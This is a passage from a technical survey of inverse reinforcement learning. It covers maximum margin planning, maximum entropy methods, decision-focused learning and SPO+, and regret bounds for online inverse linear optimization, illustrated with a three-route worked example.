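|V(π_E) − V(π)| = |Σ (ρ_E(s,a) − ρ(s,a))·R(s,a)| ≤ Σ |ρ_E(s,a) − ρ(s,a)|.

Any loss at least as large as the sum on the right therefore bounds the gap, and the hinge bounds the loss.

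Suppose the expert and the planner each follow a path of 100 steps without repeating any, and 5 of the planner's steps are not on the expert's path. The planner then misses 5 of the expert's steps, so the sum is 10 and the gap is at most 10, or 0.1 per step. This bound holds for every reward between −1 and 1, including those that are not linear in the features.

Counting only the extra steps is not enough if the paths differ in length. A shortcut that skips part of the expert's route may contain few extra steps but miss a delivery stop. Smoothing the loss so that it tolerates nearby paths also breaks the implication, because a path one cell to the side of the expert's could run along a cycle lane the whole way. Ratliff and colleagues nevertheless got somewhat better results with a smoothed loss.

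The gap can also be small when the loss is large. The mixture at (0.58, 0.57) often departs from the expert's route but earns almost as much as the expert under every reward in the linear class.

### Route planning from images and laser scans

Ratliff and colleagues tested MMP on grid maps where a path can go from each cell to any of its eight neighbors. In one experiment, the features were five color classes from a satellite image and smoothed versions of those classes. After training on a single demonstration that followed a road, the planner followed roads in a separate region. When the demonstration kept to the trees instead, the planner chose paths through the trees.

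The other experiment used laser scans from a helicopter, with features such as elevation and reflectance. On test regions, the learned paths often matched the demonstrations, and those that did not still avoided buildings and grass in favor of roads. Ratliff and colleagues compared MMP with two alternatives:

- A classifier that predicted the next move from local features was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its paths were poor. Even at 85%, if errors were independent, it would make ten correct moves in a row only about 20% of the time.
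- A regression learned costs from regions that a trainer had labeled as low, medium or high cost. The trainer had already seen MMP's cost maps, and the resulting map looked right, but its paths were significantly worse than MMP's.

These results are mostly pictures of typical paths, plus one plot of test loss, so they are better evidence for how the three methods rank than for how much better MMP performs.

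MMP depends heavily on its features. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, gave MMP only a grayscale image and blurred copies of that image. The best linear cost map was nearly uniform, so the planner drove in a straight line. Too many features can also be a problem. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested several methods on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. MMP disagreed with a law-abiding expert's actions 27.0% of the time, compared with 38.6% for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and 42.7% for a random policy. But MMP's average speed was only 1.07, while the expert's was 2.41.

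MMP also came closer to the expert's feature expectations than Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, even though that algorithm is designed to match them. The algorithm's matching guarantee may not have applied, because it covers a mixed policy in the expert's own environment, and Levine and colleagues ran the learned policies on a new stretch of highway.

### Maximum entropy

MMP commits to one reward and its optimal plan. Ziebart and colleagues instead match feature expectations with the most random distribution over paths, the one with the highest entropy, because any other choice would express preferences that the features do not justify. If transitions are deterministic, the solution has the form

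P(y) = exp(w·f(y)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f(y′)) over all paths y′. Paths with equal scores are equally likely, and each additional point of score makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose the three-route problem has a fourth route, D, with feature expectations (0.5, 0.5), and the expert alternates between C and D. The expert's feature expectations are then (0.55, 0.55). To match them, a learner has to take C on half its trips, but it could take D on the other half or split that half equally between A and B. In the maximum-entropy solution, the learner takes C on half its trips and A, B and D on a sixth each. The weights are about (5.5, 5.5), which give C a score 1.1 higher than each other route and make it three times as likely.

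The learner finds the weights by maximizing the likelihood of the demonstrations. For one demonstration y_E, this means minimizing

−log P(y_E) = log Σᵧ exp(w·f(y)) − w·f(y_E).

This resembles the hinge but uses a smooth maximum instead of the loss-augmented one, so the designer does not have to choose a loss. Its gradient is the probability-weighted average of the feature sums over all paths, minus the expert's. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so the feature expectations match and the performance guarantee holds for a planner that picks paths at random with these probabilities. A planner that optimized the learned reward would always take C, at (0.6, 0.6), and would no longer match the expert. For environments with random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behavior.

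They compared the methods on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with 22 features describing the roads and turns. Each method had to predict the driver's route between a given start and destination on 7,403 test trips.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| MMP | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Probabilities assigned one turn at a time | 77.3% | 50.4% |
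| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

MMP improved on the fastest route by less than half as much as maximum entropy did. In 2018, Osa and colleagues described maximum entropy as the dominant choice in recent work and margin maximization as popular mainly in early studies.

### When no single reward fits

Ziebart and colleagues argue that MMP has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behavior both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. They say this happens often, because people act imperfectly and care about things that planners don't model.

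MMP's response is to allow violations at a price. In its constrained form, each example has a slack variable ζᵢ, and the requirement becomes

w·fᵢ(yᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ maxᵧ (w·fᵢ(y) + Lᵢ(y)).

The objective penalizes slack, so at the minimum each ζᵢ equals the hinge loss for that example. Gammelli and colleagues consider slack an advantage over Abbeel and Ng's optimization because it makes it possible to find an informative reward when the expert is suboptimal, a case in which Abbeel and Ng's method can return zero weights.

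Slack works well when only a minority of the demonstrations are mistakes. Suppose the expert takes C on 75% of trips, A on 13% and B on 12%. No reward can make each route score higher than the other two, but for small λ the objective is still minimized at (5, 5). The planner then always takes C and does better than the expert under any reward with positive weights on both features.

But slack does not help if the expert alternates between A and B. On half the trips A has to score 1 higher than B, and on the other half B has to score 1 higher than A, so any weights that reduce the hinge on one half increase it at least as much on the other. The average hinge is therefore at least 1, and w = 0 achieves that minimum, so MMP returns the zero reward. Feature matching still finds a policy as good as the expert's, although it cannot explain the behavior either.

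Imperfect demonstrations can also distort what the learner infers from good ones. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues describe a path that makes an unnecessarily wide detour across uniform grass. A more direct path over the same grass has a lower total cost whatever the cost of grass, so each update lowers the cost of grass further, and the planner may start crossing grass where other demonstrations avoided it. To prevent this, they scale the visit counts of both paths to the same length before comparing them, so extra distance over identical terrain no longer changes the cost. In navigation tests with a nonlinear successor to MMP, this scaling reduced the loss on validation paths.

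## Comparison with decision-focused learning

Ratliff and colleagues choose a reward based on the plans it produces, and it need not be the expert's own. Decision-focused learning, a method from operations research, trains predictors in a similar way. For example, a delivery company may use one program to predict travel times and another to find the fastest route given those predictions, an arrangement known as predict-then-optimize. Decision-focused learning trains the first program based on the quality of the resulting routes rather than the accuracy of the predicted times.

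### The decision loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2022), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, study decisions with a linear cost. The decision maker picks x from a known set S and pays c·x, but does not know the cost vector c when choosing. In routing, x records which roads the vehicle takes and c lists their travel times. A model predicts costs ĉ from circumstances such as the weather and the time of day, and a solver returns x*(ĉ), the cheapest decision under the prediction. The decision loss is

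c·x*(ĉ) − c·x*(c).

This is the regret of the chosen decision, which in routing means the extra travel time from planning with predicted times. Both terms use the true costs, so the prediction affects the loss only through the decision. Doubling every predicted cost, for example, changes neither the decision nor the loss.

The three-route problem has this form if x is a route's feature expectations and c = −w, because maximizing a reward is the same as minimizing its negative.

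| True weights | Predicted weights | Euclidean error | Route chosen | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.14 | C | 0 |
| (0.58, 0.42) | (0.65, 0.35) | 0.10 | A | 0.02 |
| (0.45, 0.55) | (5, 5) | 6.36 | C | 0 |

If the true weights are (0.45, 0.55) and the learner estimates (0.55, 0.45), it is wrong about which feature matters more, but it still chooses the best route because C is best under both sets of weights. Estimating (0.65, 0.35) when the true weights are (0.58, 0.42) is a smaller error, but it makes the learner choose A instead of C, because A is better once the weight on speed exceeds 0.6. The weights (5, 5), which maximum margin planning learned from an expert who takes C, are far from the true weights but still lead to the right route. Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Decision-Focused Learning: Through the Lens of Learning to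 Rank* that the loss is zero whenever the truly best decision ranks first under the predicted costs, even if the rest of the ranking is wrong.

A perfect prediction always leads to an optimal decision, so the choice of loss matters only when the model has to make some errors. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a driver choosing between a route that always costs 1 and another whose cost depends on a measured condition, such as the weather. The second route's true cost follows a curve, but the model is a straight line. The line that fits the data best crosses a cost of 1 when the condition is about 4, while the true cost crosses it when the condition is about 1, so the driver takes the wrong route whenever the condition is between those values. A line that fits much worse but crosses at the right place gives nearly optimal decisions.

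Experiments show the same pattern. In *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) trained linear models to predict road costs on a 5×5 grid. When the true costs were a quadratic function of the inputs, minimizing squared error led to routes that cost 0.14% more than the best ones, compared with 0.12% for SPO+, the decision-focused loss of Elmachtoub and Grigas. When the true costs were a polynomial of degree eight, which a linear model fits badly, the routes cost 15.4% more with squared error and 4.4% more with SPO+.

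Decision-focused learning can do worse than minimizing squared error when the model can represent the true costs. Liu explains that decisions filter out much of the information in the data. If the predicted and true costs lead to the same route, the decision loss is zero, however far off the prediction was. Squared error still measures that difference, so a model trained on it can learn from fewer examples.

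### SPO+ as a hinge loss

The decision loss is hard to minimize directly. With true weights of (0.58, 0.42), it is zero for every predicted weight on speed between 0.4 and 0.6 and then jumps to 0.02. It is flat on both sides of the jump, so its gradient never indicates which way to change the prediction. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore minimize SPO+, which is convex in ĉ and never smaller than the decision loss:

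ℓ(ĉ, c) = maxₓ {c·x − 2ĉ·x} + 2ĉ·x*(c) − c·x*(c),

where the maximum is over all decisions x in S. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* describes it as one of the first and most widely used surrogates (2025).

This formula is a structured hinge loss, the type of loss that maximum margin planning minimizes. To see this, write r(x) = c·x − c·x*(c) for the regret of decision x under the true costs. The last term of the formula does not depend on the x inside the maximum, so it can move inside:

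ℓ(ĉ, c) = maxₓ {r(x) − 2ĉ·x} + 2ĉ·x*(c).

Now define the score of a decision as s(x) = −2ĉ·x, which is higher for decisions that the model predicts to be cheap. Then

ℓ(ĉ, c) = maxₓ {s(x) + r(x)} − s(x*(c)).

The hinge in maximum margin planning is maxᵧ {w·f(y) + L(y)} − w·f(y_E), where y_E is the expert's plan. SPO+ matches it term by term, with the optimal decision in place of the expert's plan and the regret r in place of the designer's loss L. SPO+ is therefore zero if, under the doubled predicted costs, the optimal decision beats every alternative by at least that alternative's true regret, so worse alternatives must lose by more. SPO+ bounds the decision loss for the same reason that the hinge bounds the planner's loss on a training map.

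In the three-route problem, suppose the true weights are (0.45, 0.55), so A has a regret of 0.15 and B a regret of 0.05. Under the doubled prediction (1.1, 0.9), C scores 1.2 and A scores 1.1. C's lead of 0.1 is smaller than A's regret of 0.15, so SPO+ is 0.05 even though the decision is correct. For the mistake that sends the vehicle along A, SPO+ is 0.12 and the decision loss is 0.02.

Elmachtoub and Grigas derived SPO+ by a different route. Consider the expression

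maxₓ {c·x − αĉ·x} + αĉ·x*(ĉ) − c·x*(c).

As α grows, the predicted costs dominate the maximum, and in the limit only decisions that are optimal under the prediction remain. The whole expression then falls to the decision loss, with ties broken in the worst way. Setting α = 2 gives an upper bound, and replacing x*(ĉ) with x*(c) can only raise that bound, because x*(ĉ) minimizes the predicted cost. The resulting loss is SPO+. "Smart 'Predict, then Optimize'" describes it as similar in spirit to the structured SVM and proves that it equals the hinge loss when the problem reduces to binary classification.

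The factor of 2 makes the surrogate lead to the right prediction on average. The preprint of Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) gives the subgradient of SPO+ as

2(x*(c) − x*(2ĉ − c)).

Suppose the costs in a given situation vary symmetrically around their mean c̄, and the model predicts ĉ = c̄. Then 2c̄ − c has the same distribution as c, so the two decisions in the subgradient have the same average, and the average subgradient is zero. Since SPO+ is convex, predicting the mean therefore minimizes the average SPO+ loss. The mean also leads to the best decision on average, because the cost of a decision is linear in c. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) proves bounds for the case in which training comes close to this minimum without reaching it.

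### What the true costs add to a demonstration

Computing SPO+ requires the true cost vector c for every training example, both to find the optimal decision and to calculate the regret of the alternatives. A delivery company, for example, can get c by recording each day's travel times. In maximum margin planning, the learner is given the expert's plan but not c, so the designer has to supply the loss.

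The three routes show how much information the margins contain. With true weights of (0.45, 0.55), the shortest weight vector for which SPO+ is zero is (0.225, 0.275), exactly half the true weights. Maximum margin planning with a loss of 1 for both A and B returns (5, 5), which weights the two features equally. Both methods are given that C is the best route, but only SPO+ is also given how much worse A is than B. Elmachtoub and Grigas call historical costs "richer than observations of decisions", since anyone who knows the costs can compute the optimal decision, but not the other way round.

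A learner without c can compute a similar-looking quantity by exchanging the roles of the truth and the guess. If x_E is the expert's decision, then

ĉ·x_E − ĉ·x*(ĉ)

is the expert's regret under the learner's guess. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (2023) notes that regret is convex in the costs used to evaluate a decision but not in the costs used to choose it, so this exchanged version is also easier to minimize. It is the hinge from maximum margin planning with the designer's loss set to zero. But it can be zero when the learner's own regret is large, as it is for the zero reward and for the weights (0.6, 0.4) that left A tied with C.

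### Learned dynamics and learned rewards

Decision-focused learning also works for MDPs. In *Learning MDPs from Features* (2021), a model predicts the missing parameters of an MDP, and reinforcement learning finds a policy for the predicted MDP. Training scores this policy by off-policy evaluation, which estimates its return from another policy's trajectories. On new MDPs, this approach produced higher estimated returns than training the model for accuracy.

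Whether such a score exists depends on which part of the MDP is missing. A policy's return is w*·μ(π), where the environment determines μ(π) and the reward determines w*. Suppose an engineer knows the reward but not the transition probabilities. The engineer can learn a transition model, use it to find a policy π, run that policy, measure μ(π) and multiply by w* to get the return. If the model underestimates braking distances, the car crashes and the return falls. Now suppose the engineer knows the transition probabilities but not the reward. The engineer can still find a policy using a learned reward and measure μ(π), and might find that the car spends 32% of its time in the middle lane. But the engineer can't tell from this measurement whether that is good or bad, because w* is unknown.

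Decision-focused learning can include predicting rewards. In *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026) train models that can predict rewards and transition probabilities together. They assume that the true values of both are available for every training example, so they can compute the regret during training. The model has to predict these values only for new cases.

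Learning dynamics also has a difficulty of its own. Zhao and colleagues describe a policy by its expected discounted visits to each state and action, the same variables as in the linear program of Syed and colleagues, and score these visits with the true reward. But the visits come from the predicted dynamics and may be impossible in the real environment. For example, suppose the model predicts that a gamble gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, when the true probability is 0.1. The predicted visits score 0.9, but the policy earns 0.1 on average, so a more optimistic model could score higher. Zhao and colleagues therefore add penalties for visits that violate the true flow constraints, and prove that the true parameters minimize the corrected loss. Applying this correction requires the true dynamics, just as applying SPO+ requires the true costs.

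Decision-focused training can also be used to compare policies instead of finding the best one. *DT²* (2026) trains simulation models to rank a given set of policies correctly. When the reward is unknown, there is no correct ranking to train on, because policy A ranks above policy B only if speed matters more than clearance.

The decision loss is unknown, so Abbeel and Ng require a policy to perform well under every reward in the class. They replace the loss with the worst-case gap between the policy's performance and the expert's, which the learner can estimate from the demonstrations and its model of the environment. The learner can therefore evaluate a policy without evaluating the reward that produced it.

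### The case for calling it decision-focused

Apprenticeship learning and decision-focused learning both count an error in the unknown parameters only if it affects behavior. This is why the max-margin algorithm can stop at route C without narrowing the range of possible weights.

Apprenticeship learning and decision-focused learning also ignore some of the same directions of error. In Abbeel and Ng's gridworld, where normalized feature expectations always sum to 1, adding 0.1 to all 64 weights raises every policy's normalized return by 0.1 and leaves the differences between policies unchanged. The learner doesn't need to determine this common amount to match feature expectations.

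Lee and colleagues prove a corresponding result for decision-focused learning. For decision problems with a curved objective, the gradient of the regret is the prediction error ĉ − c after rescaling by the curvature and removing every component that cannot change the decision. If the curvature is the same in all directions and the only binding constraint is that the entries of x sum to 1, this means subtracting the average error from each entry, so an error of 0.1 in every cost disappears. The result holds only while the set of binding constraints stays the same, whereas the common amount in the gridworld never matters. For linear problems, which have no curvature, Lee and colleagues add a small quadratic term and sometimes put back part of the removed error, because the gradient is otherwise too weak to train with.

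The computations are also similar, since both approaches put a solver inside the training loop and change the parameters according to the decision it returns. This can take a lot of computation, and *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates* (2025) replaces most of the solver calls with a learned estimate of the regret. The projection algorithm solves one planning problem per round, while training with SPO+ usually requires solving one problem per example in every pass through the data.

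### The case against

The main objection to the comparison is that decision-focused learning trains on an observed decision loss, which apprenticeship learning lacks. Elmachtoub and Grigas use this difference to distinguish their work from inverse optimization, where the data are decisions and there is typically one unknown objective, with no recorded samples of it. Abbeel and Ng's problem fits this description. Their learner also has no predictor that maps changing circumstances to changing rewards, and the mixed policy it returns need not be optimal for any reward.

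The two approaches also combine errors differently. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) states the usual objective of decision-focused learning as the average regret over the training examples. Suppose records showed that the true weight on speed was 0.7 on nine days out of ten and 0.3 on the tenth, and nothing predicted the weight on a given day. The average weight is 0.66, so route A earns 0.66 on average and C earns 0.6, and minimizing average regret selects A. Feature matching keeps a learner on C if the expert takes C, because A would be 0.6 behind if the reward depended only on clearance, even though no recorded day came close to that. This caution is reasonable when there are no records of the true weights, but with these records it lowers the average reward by 0.06.

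The benchmarks also differ. The decision loss compares the learner with the best possible decision, while Abbeel and Ng compare it with the expert. When c is known, the benchmark c·x*(c) is a constant that training can ignore, but Liu warns that ignoring it is no longer valid if c is only partly observed or may be anywhere in a set. In the three-route problem, if the weights can be any non-negative numbers that sum to 1, C has a regret of 0.4 when only one feature counts, and no mixture of the routes guarantees a lower regret. But C's worst-case shortfall against an expert who also takes C is zero. Comparing the learner with the expert therefore makes a useful guarantee possible, but not a guarantee about regret.

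These objections apply less to maximum margin planning, which predicts costs for new maps, averages over the training maps and scores the planner's output. In their survey *Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) allow for training data that contain the right decisions instead of the true parameters, and suggest penalizing the distance between x*(ĉ) and the observed decision. By this broader definition, maximum margin planning is a decision-focused method. Abbeel and Ng's algorithms share the aim of decision-focused learning, but calling them decision-focused would suggest that they train on a measure of decision quality, which they do not have.

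Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also covers only the environment in which the expert acted. Decision-focused learning handles changing costs, but most methods assume that the set of possible decisions stays fixed. Lee and colleagues tested what happens when that set changes after training. When they swapped the start and destination on the grid, the existing decision-focused methods became much worse, and the model trained on squared error was the most robust. They suggest that the decision-focused models had memorized good paths instead of learning costs that apply elsewhere. Squared error was also the most robust in a portfolio problem when they allowed short-selling. It did worse than their own method in a knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits, when they reduced the capacity.

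Closing route C has a similar effect in the three-route problem. If the true weights are (0.45, 0.55), the best remaining route is B, worth 0.55. A learner that estimates (0.55, 0.45) takes A and earns 0.45, so an error that previously had no effect on reward now reduces it by 0.1. The other error, estimating (0.65, 0.35) instead of (0.58, 0.42), becomes harmless because A is now the best route under both sets of weights.

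## Inverse optimization when the available choices change

Closing route C made a harmless error costly because the learner had never seen the expert choose between A and B alone. If the expert keeps driving after the closure, the learner can see its mistake and correct it. This is the problem of online inverse linear optimization. In each round t:

1. The learner receives a set Xₜ of available choices, each described by a vector of d features.
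2. It recommends x̂ₜ, the best choice in Xₜ under its current estimate ŵₜ of the expert's weights.
3. The expert takes xₜ, the best choice in Xₜ under the true weights w*, and the learner sees it.

*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares the learner to a medical resident who proposes a treatment for each patient and then sees what the attending physician chooses. The resident never sees the physician's criterion, w*, or how much worse the proposal was. The set of available treatments can change arbitrarily from patient to patient, but w* stays the same.

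The total regret after T rounds is

R_T = Σ w*·(xₜ − x̂ₜ).

The expert is optimal, so this is also the accumulated gap to the expert. In the bounds below, w* and all the choices have Euclidean length at most 1 unless stated otherwise, so each round adds at most 2 to the gap.

### Bounding a loss the learner never sees

The learner observes none of the terms in this sum. Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider nevertheless bounded it in 2017, with an argument that Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, restate. Write δₜ = xₜ − x̂ₜ for the difference between the two choices. The learner's choice is optimal under its own estimate, so ŵₜ·δₜ ≤ 0. Subtracting this term can only increase the loss:

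w*·δₜ ≤ w*·δₜ − ŵₜ·δₜ = (w* − ŵₜ)·δₜ.

Summing over rounds gives R_T ≤ Σ (ŵₜ − w*)·(x̂ₜ − xₜ). Algorithms for online linear optimization keep the right-hand side small. In each round of that problem, a learner picks a vector ŵₜ and then sees a linear loss. The right-hand side is the learner's total loss minus that of the fixed vector w*. Any standard algorithm for the problem therefore gives a regret bound proportional to √T.

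The simplest one takes a gradient step, ŵₜ₊₁ = ŵₜ + ηδₜ, which raises the weights on features that the expert's choice has more of. This is the update from maximum margin planning without the added loss. Its effect on the squared distance to w* is

‖ŵₜ₊₁ − w*‖² = ‖ŵₜ − w*‖² − 2η(w* − ŵₜ)·δₜ + η²‖δₜ‖².

Since ŵ₁ = 0, the initial squared distance is at most 1, and ‖δₜ‖² never exceeds 4. Summing over rounds gives R_T ≤ 1/(2η) + 2ηT. Setting η = 1/(2√T) makes this bound 2√T, so the average loss per round tends to zero as T grows.

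The zero vector causes no trouble here, although it makes every choice of the expert look optimal. If the learner breaks a tie wrongly at ŵ = 0, δₜ is nonzero and the step moves the estimate away from zero.

### Errors that no choice exposes

The table shows gradient steps with η = 0.06 on the route problem, where the true weights are (0.45, 0.55) and the first estimate is (0.55, 0.45). On day 4 a new route E, with features (0, 0.9), replaces route B.

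| Day | Open routes | Estimate | Learner | Expert | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | (0.55, 0.45) | C | C | 0 |
| 2 | A, B | (0.55, 0.45) | A | B | 0.10 |
| 3 | A, B | (0.49, 0.51) | B | B | 0 |
| 4 | A, E | (0.49, 0.51) | A | E | 0.045 |
| 5 | A, E | (0.43, 0.564) | E | E | 0 |

On days 1, 3 and 5 the two choices match, so δₜ is zero, the learner loses nothing and its estimate stays the same. The estimate is wrong every day, but it causes a loss only when the open routes lead the learner to choose differently from the expert. The expert's choice on day 1 does contain information about the weights, but the estimate is already consistent with it.

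*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) explains that how much one choice reveals about w* depends on the shape of the set of available choices. If the set is an ellipsoid, a single optimal choice gives the direction of w*, because only one direction is perpendicular to the surface at that point. If the optimal choice is at a corner, as route C is, w* could point in any of a range of directions.

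### From √T to a total that stops growing

A bound of 2√T still allows the total loss to grow without limit. In 2021 Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel reduced the growth to d⁴ log T, and Gollapudi and colleagues reduced it to d log T. Both methods track the region of weight vectors that could be w* and use a central point of that region as the estimate. Each round adds a constraint to the region, so the computation gets slower as T grows. Gollapudi and colleagues also found a bound that does not depend on T, but it grows exponentially in d log d.

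In January 2025 Sakaue and colleagues achieved d log T with a method whose computation per round does not grow with T. They use the online Newton step, which takes shorter steps in directions where it has already received many corrections. Write zₜ = (w* − ŵₜ)·δₜ for the terms of the upper bound, and B for the most that any of them can be. The method guarantees

Σ zₜ ≤ (constant × d log T)/η + η Σ zₜ².

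Because the expert is optimal, every zₜ is between 0 and B, so zₜ² ≤ Bzₜ. With η = 1/(5B), the last term is at most a fifth of the left-hand side, and subtracting it from both sides gives a bound of order B·d log T. In general online linear optimization, zₜ can be negative, so this step fails, and the best possible rate is √T.

In February 2026, Oki and Sakaue removed the dependence on T for M-convex sets, such as the set of all ways to pick m items out of d. A choice from an M-convex set is optimal exactly when no permitted swap of one unit between two items improves it. If a courier picks two parcels out of five, the learner can infer that each of the two is worth at least as much as each of the other three, which gives six comparisons.

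The simplest algorithm keeps a list of such comparisons and uses any estimate that agrees with them. Whenever its recommendation differs from the expert's choice, that choice adds at least one new comparison. With 15 items there are 105 pairs, so the learner makes at most 105 mistakes. For d items, the regret is of order d² if each mistake adds at most a constant to it, and a more careful choice of estimate reduces this to order d log d.

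For arbitrary sets, Dewasurendra obtained a bound of order d in August 2026, but his algorithm may need a number of tests per round that grows like T to a power proportional to d. A month later, Cai and colleagues obtained a bound of the same order with one optimization and about d² arithmetic operations per round.

### The variable-metric algorithm

The algorithm of Cai and colleagues keeps a matrix H alongside the estimate, starting from the identity matrix. H records how strongly the expert's choices have corrected the estimate in each direction. After each mistake, let vₜ = δₜ/‖δₜ‖ be the direction of the correction. The learner computes

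- sₜ = √(vₜᵀHₜ⁻¹vₜ), which is at most 1 and becomes small in directions with many earlier corrections;
- Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + (τ/sₜ)vₜvₜᵀ, which records the new correction;
- ŵₜ₊₁ = ŵₜ + αHₜ₊₁⁻¹vₜ, which moves the estimate, with shorter steps in well-explored directions.

The constants are τ = 1/(6d) and α = 1/(2√3·d).

Write eₜ = vₜ·(w* − ŵₜ) for the error of the estimate along vₜ. By the inequality from 2017, the loss in round t is at most ‖δₜ‖eₜ ≤ 2eₜ, so it is enough to bound the sum of the eₜ. The proof again follows the squared distance to w*, now measured with H:

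Dₜ² = (ŵₜ − w*)ᵀHₜ(ŵₜ − w*).

Each mistake changes it in three ways. Moving towards w* lowers it by 2αeₜ, the length of the step adds at most α²sₜ², and enlarging H adds τeₜ²/sₜ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality eₜ ≤ Dₜsₜ, so the last increase is at most τDₜeₜ. The constants keep Dₜ below √3, which makes τDₜ at most α. Therefore,

Dₜ₊₁² ≤ Dₜ² − αeₜ + α²sₜ²,

and summing gives α Σ eₜ ≤ 1 + α² Σ sₜ².

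The remaining step is to bound Σ sₜ². Cai and colleagues use the trace of H^(−1/2), the sum of 1/√λ over the eigenvalues λ of H. This trace starts at d, never becomes negative, and falls by at least τsₜ²/4 with each mistake, so Σ sₜ² ≤ 4d/τ = 24d². This gives α Σ eₜ ≤ 1 + 2 = 3 and R_T ≤ 6/α = 12√3·d, or about 21d, for any number of rounds.

Dividing by sₜ in the update of H removes the logarithm. In one dimension, H is a number h, and sₜ² = 1/h. With the division, h grows by τ√h per mistake, so √h grows at a steady rate and sₜ² shrinks like 1/t², which has a finite sum. Without it, h grows by τ per mistake and sₜ² shrinks like 1/t, whose sum grows like log T.

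### From d to √d

In September 2026, Sakaue proved in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* that expected regret of order √d is possible for every T. His learner compares the available choices in pairs and draws its recommendation at random. The recommendation need not be optimal for any estimate of w* that the learner held before seeing the choices. He proved that each round finishes, but not that it takes polynomial time, and asked whether an efficient algorithm could achieve the same rate.

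Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, answered yes in October by modifying the variable-metric algorithm. The older algorithm takes steps of order 1/d because every addition to H permanently increases the measured distance to w*, so the additions must be small. The new one cancels an addition once the estimate has moved far enough in the direction of that addition, which offsets most of the increase. The learner can then make larger additions and take steps of order 1/√d, and its regret is at most 12.75√d. Additions this large have to be cancelled. In an example Gupta and colleagues give, the estimate could travel a total distance of at most 3/√d without cancellation, so for d ≥ 10 it would never reach a w* of length 1.

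The table shows the total regret that each bound allows for 15 features.

| Learner | 100 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Cai and colleagues | 312 | 312 | 312 |
| Sakaue | 8.1 million | 8.1 million | 8.1 million |
| Gupta and colleagues | 49 | 49 | 49 |

Sakaue's constant is 2²¹, so with 15 features his bound is weaker than the trivial limit of 2 per round until about four million rounds have passed. The bound settles how regret grows with d, but its numerical value has little practical use. Gradient steps have the best guarantee for roughly the first 600 rounds.

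AI systems built on Google's Gemini models produced the main proofs in the papers by Cai and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues, and the human authors then checked them. Both results are only weeks old, but Gupta and colleagues also report verifying all of their results in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs.

### Why a lower bound of order d does not contradict √d

Sakaue and colleagues proved in 2025 that every learner's regret is at least of order d. This does not contradict the √d result, because the two results use different units.

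In the 2025 lower bound, each entry of w* is 1/√d or −1/√d, with a random sign. In round t, the available choices are the points on the t-th axis between −B√d/4 and B√d/4, so only the t-th sign matters, and the learner has no information about it. The learner's expected loss is B/4 per round, or Bd/4 after d rounds. If B is fixed, the segment of available choices gets longer as d grows.

For d = 100 and B = 1, the choices reach from −2.5 to 2.5 and the expected regret is 25. Shrinking them to length 1 divides the regret by 2.5, to 10, or √100. In general, choices of length 1 correspond to B = 4/√d, so the expected regret, Bd/4, becomes √d.

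Other papers change the length of w* instead. Dewasurendra's lower bound of order d uses entries of 1 and −1, so w* has length √d. Cai and colleagues calculate that rescaling w* to length 1 reduces the bound to √d/2. Oki and Sakaue also prove a lower bound of order d, but they limit the loss in a round to a constant and do not limit the length of w*. The upper bound of Gupta and colleagues also scales with the length of w*, and becomes 12.75d if w* can have length √d.

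### Correcting the learner only after mistakes

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study MDPs in which the task changes. The reward in each task is w* + uₜ, where w* describes what the expert cares about in every task and uₜ is a known reward specific to that task. For a self-driving car, uₜ might reward parallel parking, while w* covers courtesy, such as not boxing in other vehicles. The transition probabilities and starting states may also change between tasks.

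In each task, the learner proposes a policy. If the policy's normalized value is within ε of the best possible, the expert does nothing. Otherwise, the expert counts a mistake and demonstrates an optimal policy.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains w* and plans with its center ŵ. After a mistake, let δ be the expert's normalized occupancy minus the learner's, with one entry per state. The learner's policy was optimal for ŵ + uₜ but more than ε short under w* + uₜ, so

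(w* + uₜ)·δ > ε and (ŵ + uₜ)·δ ≤ 0.

Subtracting removes uₜ and leaves (w* − ŵ)·δ > ε. This places w* in one half of the ellipsoid, and the learner replaces the ellipsoid with the smallest one that contains this half. Each replacement multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). The cuts never remove weights that differ from w* by less than ε/2 in every entry, so the volume cannot shrink forever. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

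2d(d+1) · log(4√d/ε).

An environment with 16 states has d = 15 unknown rewards, because rewards are measured relative to that of one reference state. For ε = 0.05, the bound is about 2,750 mistakes. Amin and colleagues prove that any learner must make at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case.

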